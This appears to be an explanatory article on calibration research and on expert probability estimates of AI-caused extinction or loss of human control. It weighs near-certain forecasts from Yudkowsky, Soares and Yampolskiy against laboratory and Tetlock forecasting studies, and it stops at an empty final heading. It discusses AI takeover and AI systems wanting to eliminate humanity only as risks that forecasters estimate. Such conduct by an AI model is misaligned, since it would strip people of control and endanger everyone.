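# Expert Overconfidence and Near-Certain Estimates of AI Catastrophe

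## What is calibration, and who is nearly certain of AI catastrophe?

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Psychologists and forecasting researchers measure it by collecting many judgments with probabilities attached and counting how many came true. Calibration has become part of the debate about artificial intelligence because a few people who have studied AI for years put the probability of AI catastrophe at 95 percent or more. AI catastrophe here means human extinction, or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. Most others who publish an estimate give a much lower one, and some of them consider the highest estimates overconfident. Judging that criticism requires knowing how far past judgments can help assess an estimate like 95 percent, and exactly what the people who give such estimates are predicting.

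### Stated confidence and hit rates

A person's stated confidence is the probability she gives for a claim being true or an event happening. Suppose a forecaster gives 95 percent to each of 20 forecasts on unrelated questions. If her numbers are good, about one forecast should fail, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. Her hit rate at that level of confidence is the share of forecasts that came true. With one miss, it is 19 out of 20, or 95 percent, and her calibration at that level is perfect. (In symbols, a forecaster is calibrated if P(event | she states p) = p for every p she uses.) With five misses, her hit rate is 75 percent, twenty points below her stated confidence, and that gap is overconfidence. Overconfidence describes her record and doesn't by itself mean that she reasoned badly, since she may have had bad luck or an unusually tricky set of questions.

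Luck matters a good deal with only 20 forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is 95 percent confident in each one would get all 20 right about 36 percent of the time and miss exactly one about 38 percent of the time. She would miss three or more about 8 percent of the time, so three misses are weak evidence of overconfidence. She would miss five or more only about once in 400 such sets, so a critic could fairly conclude that a forecaster with that many misses is overconfident.

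One forecast is little evidence of whether a forecaster is calibrated. Suppose a critic wants to know whether the events a forecaster calls 95 percent likely happen 95 percent of the time or only 80 percent. If the predicted event happens, that favors 95 percent by a ratio of only 95 to 80. If it doesn't happen, that favors 80 percent by 20 to 5. This fourfold ratio is some evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't refute the forecaster, because a calibrated forecaster would also miss one time in 20. A single miss does refute a forecast of 100 percent, because that forecast rules out any chance of a miss.

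Researchers usually have judgments at many levels of confidence, and they plot the hit rate against the stated confidence to get a calibration curve. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. An overconfident forecaster's curve runs below the diagonal at the high end and above it at the low end. A person who gives an event a 2 percent chance is 98 percent confident that it won't happen. If 10 percent of such events do happen, she is as overconfident as someone whose 98 percent predictions fail one time in ten. An estimate of AI catastrophe very close to zero is therefore as open to criticism for overconfidence as one very close to 100 percent.

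Good forecasting requires both calibration and resolution, the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. In a town where it rains on 60 days out of 200, a forecaster who says 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet. Suppose a second forecaster says 90 percent on 50 of the mornings and 10 percent on the other 150, and it rains on 45 of the first group and 15 of the second. She is just as well calibrated, and she also has resolution. A forecaster who gave every question the same middling number, out of fear of overconfidence, would have none.

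### What the estimates of catastrophe claim

People in the field call their estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe "p(doom)", but they use the term for different events. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The estimates also cover different periods, and only some assume that somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in every capacity. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends separating the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the chance all things considered. The post says that how hard the technology is to handle is a fairly different question from how competently humanity will behave.

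The best-known near-certain claim is conditional. It comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its thesis, as The Decoder quotes it, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". That sentence gives no percentage or date. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay that both men and other MIRI writers had posted that August, used slightly softer words. It said that under much the same conditions "the expected outcome is human extinction", but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert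 it.

A reviewer for Lawfare called the book's thesis unproven, objecting that it depends on how hard it is to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Yudkowsky and Soares still think the answer is an easy call.

Yudkowsky also once put the chance that AI would kill him at 99.5 percent, according to a reporter's recollection of their first meeting in the New York Times profile *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). In the reporter's account, the estimate has no time period or conditions. It also seems at odds with Yudkowsky's stated dislike of such numbers. In the thread that the LessWrong post reproduces, he complains that p(doom) works socially like an astrological sign, that people with the same number may have wildly different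 models of the world, and that most people lack the basic calibration training needed to state one meaningfully. He would rather ask what minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction. If he must have a probability, he wants it conditional on what people do.

Soares has been more specific about timing. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a podcast host asked him whether there was more than a 50 percent chance that humans won't be around in ten years. Soares replied, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade." He likened his confidence to predicting a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, where he is sure of the result but less sure which piece delivers checkmate. But he also said, "I don't think it's inevitable."

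These statements fit together once the condition is made explicit. Leaving aside other routes to disaster,

P(catastrophe within ten years) ≈ P(superintelligence within ten years) × P(catastrophe | superintelligence).

If Soares puts the last factor at 95 percent (an illustration; he gave no such breakdown), an overall figure above 50 percent requires only that the chance of superintelligence within the decade be above about 53 percent. He can be nearly certain what would follow from building it and quite unsure whether people will build it in time, or will stop. The charge of overconfidence then applies to the conditional claim, which nobody can score as a forecast unless someone builds superintelligence. A commenter under the post on p(doom) argues that developers would build it with whatever techniques they have by then, not present ones, so the conditional number may badly overstate the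 actual risk. The strength of that objection depends on how broadly one reads "anything remotely like".

The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gives an even higher estimate. In an interview for Info-Tech Research Group, Geoff Nielson said Yampolskiy had put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI in the next hundred years at 99.99 percent, and asked whether the figure was missing a couple of nines. Yampolskiy answered, "Keep adding nines." He explained that he keeps meeting people whose reasons for expecting doom are independent of his own, and that logically he has to add another nine each time. This is a strong assumption, because each added nine divides the chance of escape by ten, so every new reason would have to be 90 percent sufficient by itself and independent of all the earlier ones.

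It is also unclear whether the 99.99 percent estimate is conditional on superintelligence being built. Yampolskiy's reasoning begins with the observation that people seem to be creating human-level AI, with superintelligence soon after. In September 2026, he said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that if we build general superintelligence, we could not control it, because control would take "a perpetual safety machine" that never fails. He called for a permanent ban. Taken literally, his hundred-year estimate implies that such a ban has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing humanity safely through the century. The number makes more sense as an estimate of what happens if the ban fails, though Nielson did not phrase the question that way.

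Many of the people who build AI, or used to, are in the middle range. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* gives Hubinger's own figure as ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities, including himself, is "really just making a wild guess". His own estimates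 have varied. Bensinger and colleagues quote him at 10 percent within 20 years and, in April 2024, at more than 50 percent with no time frame, while Axios gives a more recent estimate of 10 to 20 percent.

Paul Christiano's estimates show how much the wording of a forecast matters. Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. He wrote then that he expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment". In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him two months later as saying that the next year alone carries "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more if developers go full speed ahead. Mowshowitz summarizes Christiano's view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers go as fast as possible. A 10 percent risk over one year is much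 more alarming than Hubinger's 10 percent over ten. If the annual risk stayed constant, the cumulative risk would reach 65 percent in a decade (1 − 0.9¹⁰), although Christiano did not say it would stay constant.

The definition of the event can matter as much as the period. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander considers the first AIs that humans could no longer stop. He gives a 20 percent chance that they will want to eliminate humanity, given the effort companies now put into safety. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a 30 percent chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in another way, such as by an abhorrent regime or a nuclear war along the way. The combined probability is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44. He could therefore honestly report either 20 or 44 percent, depending on what he counts as doom.

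People who put the chance of AI catastrophe near zero seldom give a figure. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, calls any guess a wild one but, according to Axios, considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The psychologist Steven Pinker has been skeptical of such scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports Alexander's odds of extinction as between one in five and one in three, and notes that these are higher than Marco Rubio's odds of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Superforecasters, people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, did give figures in a 2022 tournament. Their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, which amounts to 99.6 percent confidence that it won't happen.

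The table lists these estimates and two more that Axios and its companion piece report. "None" in the period column means the statement has no end date.

| Who and when | Estimate | Event | Period | Assumes superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | "will die" | Extinction | None | Yes, built with methods like today's |
| Yudkowsky, 2025 or earlier | 99.5% | AI kills the reporter | None | No |
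| Soares, October 2026 | Over 50% | Humanity is gone | 10 years | No |
| Yampolskiy, undated | 99.99% | Extinction-level event | 100 years | Unclear |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | Loss of control | 1 year | No |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction | 10 years | No |
| Alexander, 2026 | 20%, or 44% on the wider definition | AIs want humanity gone, or its potential is curtailed | None | Yes, or AI that humans can no longer stop |
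| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | No |
| Elon Musk, reported in 2026 | About 20% | "Doom" | None | No |
| Hinton, reported in 2026 | 10–20% | Extinction | None | No |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction | By 2100 | No |
| LeCun, reported in 2026 | Far below nuclear holocaust | "Doom" | None | No |

Critics of the highest estimates argue that near-certain judgments have a poor record and deserve less weight. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Defenders answer that statistics on other people's errors do not refute a sound argument about a new kind of event. The Guardian's reviewer concedes that a person can be overconfident and a serial doom-monger "and still be right".

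## How often are people right when they say they are certain?

The claim that near-certain judgments have a poor record rests primarily on laboratory experiments with quiz questions, which researchers can score the same day. *Knowing with Certainty*, a 1977 paper by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, reports the central experiments, in which people who said they were certain were right about four times in five.

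### The 1977 experiments

The 361 volunteers in Experiment 1 answered general-knowledge questions in four formats and gave the probability that each answer was right. Some supplied their own answers ("What is absinthe?"), and some judged a single statement ("Absinthe is a precious stone"). Others saw two possible answers, such as a precious stone and a liqueur. Some of these people picked one and gave a probability between 50 and 100 percent, while the rest gave a probability between 0 and 100 percent for an answer the experimenters had chosen.

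Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that 72 to 83 percent of the answers people called certain were right, depending on the question format. Well-calibrated people would have gotten all of them right. Rounding can't explain the gap, because someone who rounds 99.6 percent up to 100 should still be wrong only about once in 250 answers.

The percentage scale leaves little room at the top, though, and some people may not have understood it, so Experiment 2 used odds. The experimenters gave 66 people 106 pairs of causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning, and asked which cause in each pair kills more Americans and what the odds were that their answer was right. Odds of 3:1 mean a probability of 75 percent, and odds of 100:1 mean about 99 percent. According to Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, stated odds matched accuracy fairly well up to about 3:1, but accuracy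 hardly rose as the stated odds increased from 3:1 to 100:1.

| Stated confidence | Hit rate if calibrated | Hit rate found | Odds that would have fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 99.0% | 73% | 2.7:1 |
| 1,000:1 | 99.9% | 81% | 4.3:1 |
| 1,000,000:1 | 99.9999% | 90% | 9:1 |
| "Certain" (Experiment 1) | 100% | 72–83% | 2.6:1 to 4.9:1 |

People who gave odds of a million to one were right more often than people who gave odds of a hundred to one, so the higher odds carried some information. But the stated odds grew by a factor of 10,000, while the odds that matched people's actual accuracy grew by a factor of a little over three. People who said a million to one were wrong on one answer in ten, whereas a calibrated person would almost never be wrong at those odds in a lifetime of quizzes. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 percent is equivalent to odds of 9,999:1, which falls between those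 two levels.

In a later experiment, people gave odds that were much too high even after being taught what odds mean. They heard a 20-minute lecture on odds and probability and received a chart for converting one into the other, but they still gave odds of at least 50:1 where about 4:1 would have been right, and 1,000:1 where 5:1 would have been. Extreme odds were also much too high when the experimenters asked general-knowledge questions. This matters because causes of death might be an unusual topic, since the news covers some kinds of death far more than others.

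People might not have taken the numbers seriously, so the experimenters asked 42 of them whether they would bet money on the answers to which they had given odds of 50:1 or better. Thirty-nine said yes. By Plous's account, those bets would have lost them more than $140 in total. In the last experiment, 13 of 19 people agreed to play for real money, and they missed 46 of the 387 answers they had rated at 50:1 or higher. Calibrated players would have missed at most about eight (387/51). Each of the 13 would have lost between $1 and $11, but the experimenters waived the losses. The six who declined may have doubted their own odds, but most people were willing to bet on theirs.

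The subjects of these experiments were mostly volunteers answering quiz questions. They weren't experts on the topics, and they weren't making forecasts. Some of the questions may also have invited a particular wrong answer, which would make the people who gave it look more overconfident than they usually are.

Other ways of asking made little difference. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, had people sort questions into piles before giving each pile a probability. This made them compare questions and think less about producing numbers. Apart from a few small improvements, they did about as well as people in earlier studies.

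### How typical the result is

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), an earlier survey of the field, compared several groups who had chosen between two answers and stated their confidence. One group was 40 armed forces personnel at the Defense Intelligence School, who answered questions such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation. The others included 19 employees of the Oregon Research Institute and a group of British undergraduates. The three groups' calibration curves were similar. When people were 90 percent confident, they were typically right about 75 percent of the time.

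Knowing the subject did not in itself improve calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues described a test in which psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other subjects. The students got 76 percent right on both halves and were no better calibrated on psychology.

Results were worse when people had to estimate a quantity. In these studies, people gave a range that they were 98 percent sure contained the true value, so the value should have fallen outside it 2 percent of the time. In most of the studies in the 1976 review, it fell outside 20 to 50 percent of the time. Plous reports that the average in the 1982 edition of the review was 32 percent, over nearly 15,000 judgments.

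In two of the studies, people remained overconfident even when given feedback or relevant data. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tested students, most of them at Harvard Business School, then told them how badly they had done and urged them to spread out their extreme values. In two of the groups, the share of true values outside the students' ranges fell from 39 percent to 23 percent, still more than ten times too many. In the other study, Thomas Brown gave people years of past figures with each question. For 11 of his 14 questions, the range from the historical minimum to the maximum contained the true value. His subjects' ranges missed it 42 percent of the time, apparently because they trusted their own ideas over the past figures.

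But how often certain answers are right varies widely, depending on whether the task is one a person can actually be certain about. The review includes a practice exam in which 20 college students put probabilities on the four possible answers to each question. They were completely certain in 77 percent of their responses, and 98.7 percent of those were right. They had presumably studied the material and could tell when they knew an answer. At the other extreme, subjects in a Swedish researcher's stock market study predicted which of five ranges a stock's movement would fall into. They were completely certain of only 40 of their 7,896 forecasts, and 12 of those 40 (30 percent) were right.

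One of the reviewed studies involved forecasts of world events, and its participants were fairly well calibrated. In the early 1970s, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked 150 Israeli students to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as a meeting with Mao. Over 1,921 judgments, the students' calibration curve stayed close to the diagonal, except for a dip at 70 percent and departures at the two ends, where they had said 0 or 100 percent.

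Higher stakes do not clearly improve or worsen calibration. Plous cites the same practice exam as evidence that incentives increase overconfidence, because a second group, whose scores counted toward a grade, said they were completely certain even more often. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought that group's calibration also looked worse, but warned that there was too little data to conclude anything.

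### Larger and newer studies

Most subjects in the early studies were students. Egan (2024), in *The UK public is overconfident*, gave 30 true-or-false statements to each of 2,024 people chosen to represent British adults. Their average confidence was 83 percent, but they got only 68 percent right. Egan classed 81 percent as overconfident, meaning their average confidence was at least five percentage points above their accuracy. The median person spent eight minutes on the survey, and pay didn't depend on the score, so the survey measured quick impressions.

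The largest recent study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), tested people whose jobs depend on judging uncertainty. It collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defense colleges between 2015 and 2023. Most were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements to which the officials gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and those to which they gave a 95 percent chance were true 62 percent of the time. The officials made 6,835 judgments with complete certainty, giving a chance of either 0 or 100 percent, and more than a quarter of these were wrong, which is close to the error rate of the 1977 volunteers.

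The officials were also overconfident when they answered in words instead of numbers. A random subset used phrases that American intelligence agencies recommend, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. Their profession did not seem to give them an advantage, since 775 people recruited online took one of the same surveys and were about as overconfident. The officials did somewhat worse on the 2,546 judgments that were forecasts, though Friedman cautions that those questions may have been harder. The surveys also captured intuitions, whereas an official preparing a real assessment would have had more time and evidence, and colleagues to consult.

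Friedman found that the officials' high estimates were further off than their low ones. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, a gap of 33 points, while statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, a gap of 22 points. To test whether the wording of the questions caused this difference, he asked half the officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs they added up to 110 percent on average, which means the officials tended to overestimate the chance of whichever claim they were asked about.

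Some recent surveys found less overconfidence. In *Do opinion leaders know more?*, a 2026 survey of 2,022 people on agricultural facts, 52 percent were overconfident, but about 29 percent were underconfident. In another 2026 survey, *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, medical residents answered 81 percent of the questions correctly but were confident in only 64 percent of their answers. Their confident answers were right 91 percent of the time. The questions were fairly easy and came from the residents' own profession, and people who are confident in an answer are not necessarily certain of it. Even so, half of the residents were confident in at least one wrong answer out of 13 questions.

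### What training does

Yudkowsky's complaint that most people lack the calibration training needed to state a p(doom) has some support. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave the same 500 questions to three groups. Twelve people had no training. Fifteen had earlier completed 3 or 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with feedback on their calibration after every session. The other eight, who included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves, were researchers and assistants who had read the literature on overconfidence.

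| Group | Answers called certain | Hit rate for those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.4% | 85% |
| Trained | 9.6% | 96% |
| Calibration researchers | 7.7% | 97% |

The trained people and the researchers improved mainly by claiming certainty less often. The untrained group made about 200 mistakes while certain, and the researchers made about nine. Two of the researchers never claimed certainty. But every one of the researchers was underconfident overall. On average, they were 68 percent confident and 75 percent correct. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that the researchers had been determined not to be overconfident and had overcorrected.

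A much shorter lesson also has some effect. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. He scored all the officials by the average squared gap between the probability they stated and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. The informed group scored 0.274 and the others 0.291. Answering 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.250, better than the average in either group.

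### Why false certainty feels like knowledge

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein argue that people are overconfident because they often infer an answer when they believe they are remembering it. Suppose someone is asked whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. She correctly remembers that potatoes were the staple of Irish peasants and that a potato blight caused a famine, and wrongly infers that potatoes come from Ireland. She is as sure of the answer as she is of the memory, because she doesn't notice that she has made an inference and so doesn't question it.

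The psychologist Gordon Pitz had proposed something similar in 1974. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, he thought that people solve a complicated problem one part at a time and, to save effort, treat the results of the early parts as certain when they work on the later ones. Suppose an answer is right only if three independent steps all hold, and each step is 90 percent reliable. The answer has a 73 percent chance of being right (0.9³), but a person who examines only the last step will say 90 percent. If the last step is certain and the first two are still 90 percent reliable, she will say she is certain but be right only 81 percent of the time.

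Pitz also suggested that people judge how uncertain they are by how many ways of reaching an answer occur to them. Someone who knows little may think of only one, and so feel sure. He tested this by asking for ranges that should contain the truth a third of the time. They contained it 23 percent of the time for the populations of countries, about which he assumed his subjects knew little, 27 percent for the heights of famous buildings, and 47 percent for the ages of famous people. This is the pattern he expected, although the ranges for ages contained the truth more often than they should have, and he had guessed which topics his subjects knew more about.

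None of this is established. Lichtenstein and colleagues wrote in 1976 that psychological theory was "largely absent" from the research they reviewed. They also discussed a rival explanation from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, that a person asked for a range starts from her best guess and moves too little away from it in either direction, which makes the range too narrow. This explains narrow ranges well. But if people start from 50 percent when they judge a value that someone else has supplied, it also predicts that they will be underconfident, and Pitz had found overconfidence in that case.

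A newer experiment modestly supports the idea that inference is the weak point. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, 59 people answered ten general-knowledge questions and three short reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. They did about equally well on both, with 66 and 62 percent correct. On average, they underestimated their quiz scores, guessing 5.9 out of ten when the true figure was 6.6, but overestimated their reasoning scores, guessing 2.4 out of three when the true figure was 1.9. Part of this difference may come from the tempting wrong answers in the reasoning problems.

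More information can make people more overconfident. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists and students a case study of a troubled young man in four installments and asked them the same questions about him after each one. After the first installment they got 26 percent of the answers right, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing, and were 33 percent confident. They grew more confident with each installment, but their accuracy didn't rise significantly. By the end more than 90 percent of them were overconfident.

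Ordinary experience does little to correct overconfidence. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people don't naturally group events by the probability they gave them, so a person whose 90 percent predictions come true half the time is unlikely to notice. Faulty memory makes such errors even harder to detect. When Fischhoff and Beyth later asked their students what probabilities they had given to possible events on Nixon's trips, the students remembered higher probabilities than they had stated for events that happened and lower ones for events that didn't.

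## How often do experts' near-certain forecasts come true?

People who forecast AI catastrophe are often specialists, unlike most of the quiz-takers in those experiments, and they are predicting something that hasn't happened yet. The closest large body of evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began in the mid-1980s to ask political experts how likely various events were, then waited to see which ones happened.

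### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports forecasts that 284 experts made over about 20 years. They were political scientists, economists, journalists, intelligence analysts and others whose work involved some forecasting. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins explains that each question had three possible outcomes. For example, experts might be asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between. They rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, so a rating of 7 meant a 70 percent chance.

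Experts who used the ends of this scale were often wrong. In a New York Times review of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), a later book about unusually good forecasters, Leonard Mlodinow writes that about 27 percent of the outcomes the experts called sure things didn't happen, and about 15 percent of those they gave little or no chance did. When the older book came out in a new edition, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when his experts were 90 percent confident something would happen, it happened more like 70 percent of the time. By these rounded figures, outcomes the experts called sure things happened only slightly more often than those they gave a 90 percent chance.

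The three-way format may be the only reason the experts seem to have been better at ruling outcomes out than at picking the right one. An expert who gives 10 to one outcome has to give 0 to the other two, and if the sure thing fails, one of those two happens. If 27 percent of sure things failed, 13.5 percent of the accompanying zeros would come true, which is close to the 15 percent in the review. The two figures probably include many of the same mistakes, so they are not good evidence that experts are more reliable when they put a probability near zero.

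The coarse scale explains only a little of the error. An expert who was 96 percent sure had to choose between 9 and 10, and 10 was closer. A calibrated expert who rounded this way could have been wrong on up to 5 percent of the forecasts she rated 10, but not on 27 percent. A forecaster who is 97 percent sure and one who, like Yampolskiy, is 99.99 percent sure would both choose 10, so the study can't be used to tell them apart.

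Accounts of the study differ on its size. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, mention some 28,000 predictions, while Mlodinow's review mentions 82,361. This is probably because the larger number counts every rating and the smaller one counts each set of three ratings as a single prediction, since 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450.

The study is famous for a joke that the average expert was about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts. The chimp stood for a rule that gave each of the three outcomes an equal chance. According to Collins, experts barely beat this rule and lost to simple rules that predicted more of the same. They did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. The economist Bryan Caplan objects that the questions favored the chimp because they were hard and had few possible answers. In *Superforecasting*,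 Tetlock complains that the joke has distorted his finding, which was that the average expert did little better than guessing on many of the questions, not all of them. Experts beat chance most easily on questions about the next year, and came close to the chimp's level on questions three to five years ahead. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock said the British politician Michael Gove's use of the book to dismiss what experts said about Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous" misreading.

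Overconfidence also depended on what the experts were forecasting. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that experts in Tetlock's study were overconfident by an average of 12 percentage points. The figure was over 20 points when they forecast long-term outcomes in their own field, and only about 3 points when they forecast short-term outcomes in someone else's. Specialists weren't noticeably less accurate than outsiders, but their knowledge raised their confidence more than their accuracy. This is a concern for anyone who relies on specialists' estimates of AI catastrophe, because those are long-term forecasts in the specialists' own field.

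Collins says that few of the experts allowed for the possibility that their whole understanding of a situation was wrong, a habit that would produce this result. Suppose an expert thinks an event is 95 percent likely if her theory is right and 40 percent likely if it's wrong, and she is 80 percent sure of the theory. Her overall probability should be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84. Tetlock's experts almost always reported the kind of estimate that assumes the theory is right, which in this example is 95 percent.

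### Foxes and hedgehogs

Experts' accuracy depended on how they thought, not on their politics, their qualifications or whether they had access to classified information. Tetlock described two styles of thinking, using names borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain events in many fields with one big idea, while foxes draw on many ideas and sources and are comfortable when these conflict. Tetlock placed experts along a continuum between the two, so most people are a mixture.

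Gardner and Tetlock write that hedgehogs were far more likely than foxes to call an outcome "certain" or "impossible", and that random guessing would have beaten them soundly. Foxes talked more about possibilities and probabilities. They beat random guessing and sometimes simple extrapolation rules, though not by much. Foxes had both better calibration and better resolution, so they weren't merely being cautious.

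Hedgehogs also changed their minds less than foxes after unexpected results. Tetlock calculated how far the experts should have shifted their views, given the odds they had stated beforehand. By Collins's account, foxes moved about 59 percent of that distance and hedgehogs 19 percent. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more convinced of the view that had just failed.

A hedgehog, in Tetlock's sense, can believe in any big idea. His examples include free-marketeers, socialists, environmental "doomsters" who think the apocalypse is near, and "boomsters" who expect the opposite. Predicting doom, even with high probability, therefore doesn't by itself make someone a hedgehog. A person might be nearly certain of AI catastrophe because one theory dominates her thinking, which would make her a hedgehog, or because she has considered many kinds of evidence and they all point the same way.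 Someone who dismisses the risk because technology has always worked out well is also reasoning like a hedgehog.

Hedgehogs did much better as a group than individually. The average of all their forecasts was more accurate than 95 percent of individual hedgehogs, and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, because their extreme errors ran in different directions and partly canceled out. This is a reason to give a single near-certain forecast some weight in an average, even if the forecaster would be unreliable alone. Averaging helps only if the group is varied, because it doesn't remove the common error of people who share one big idea.

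A group can sometimes justifiably be more confident than any of its members. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Tetlock gives the example of a leader whose advisers all give an event a 70 percent chance. If one relies on satellite images, another on human informants and another on broken codes, the leader should be more than 70 percent confident, because each has evidence the others lack. If the three start from even odds and their evidence is fully independent, the combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93 percent. If they have all read the same report, the leader should stay at 70 percent. Yampolskiy assumes independent evidence when he adds nines. People who worry about AI often read and argue with one another, so their evidence is probably only partly independent.

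Foxes, however, could imagine how almost any scenario might come true, and gave each one too high a probability. Tetlock found this in an exercise about whether Canada would break apart. He first asked for the probabilities of the basic outcomes, which correctly added up to 1. He then split the outcomes into detailed scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The probabilities of these scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes. Even after foxes scaled their numbers down to add up to 1, their accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level. Someone who estimates the risk from AI by adding up the probabilities of many routes to disaster could easily make the same mistake, as could someone who adds up the probabilities of many ways things might turn out fine.

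Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the media favor pundits who project confidence and tell a powerful story, and that these pundits are on average worse forecasters than their duller colleagues. In his example, the 2016 American presidential election, the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70 percent chance of winning, while the most overconfident gave her 95 or 98 percent. Her defeat is some evidence against the higher estimates, but it's only one election. If confident people get more attention, the estimates of AI catastrophe that reach the public will be more extreme, in both directions, than those of the field as a whole.

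### What experts said after they were wrong

Many of Tetlock's experts didn't accept that a failed forecast counted against them, often arguing that they had nearly been right. For example, an expert who had been sure that Quebec would leave Canada could fairly say that a tiny shift in votes would have proved him right, since the separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point. By the same reasoning, a skeptic who had given secession a 10 percent chance was almost badly wrong and should admit it. The argument should also excuse rivals whose forecasts narrowly failed, but Collins reports that almost no one applied it to them. Tetlock gave a 1998 article on the subject the subtitle "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right".

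Other experts said they had made "the right mistake", because overestimating a danger is safer than underestimating it. This can be a good reason to act on a small risk, but it isn't a reason to report that the risk is large. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI disaster is 20 percent can demand drastic precautions without saying it is 90 percent. Tetlock tried several ways of adjusting the scores to allow for such defenses, and hedgehogs still did worse than foxes.

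Some hedgehogs said that they were right about the trend and wrong only about the timing, because the questions covered too short a period for irreversible changes to show. This could be true of any one of them, but of at most a few, because they held opposing views of where the world was heading. The defense also makes a forecast much harder to refute, because it replaces a failed prediction, such as a collapse within five years, with one that has no deadline.

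By the end of the study, experts who had started out thinking they were good forecasters sounded as if they doubted that anyone could forecast. Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, though foxes did this less. Fischhoff and Beyth found the same error among their students.

There is reason to be lenient with the experts, who answered a long, anonymous survey with nothing at stake and probably gave many answers off the top of their heads. An expert who has worked on a single question for 20 years is in a different position. But as Collins points out, these conditions don't explain why the experts did so poorly in their own fields, where they might be expected to have already thought about the questions.

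### The Good Judgment Project

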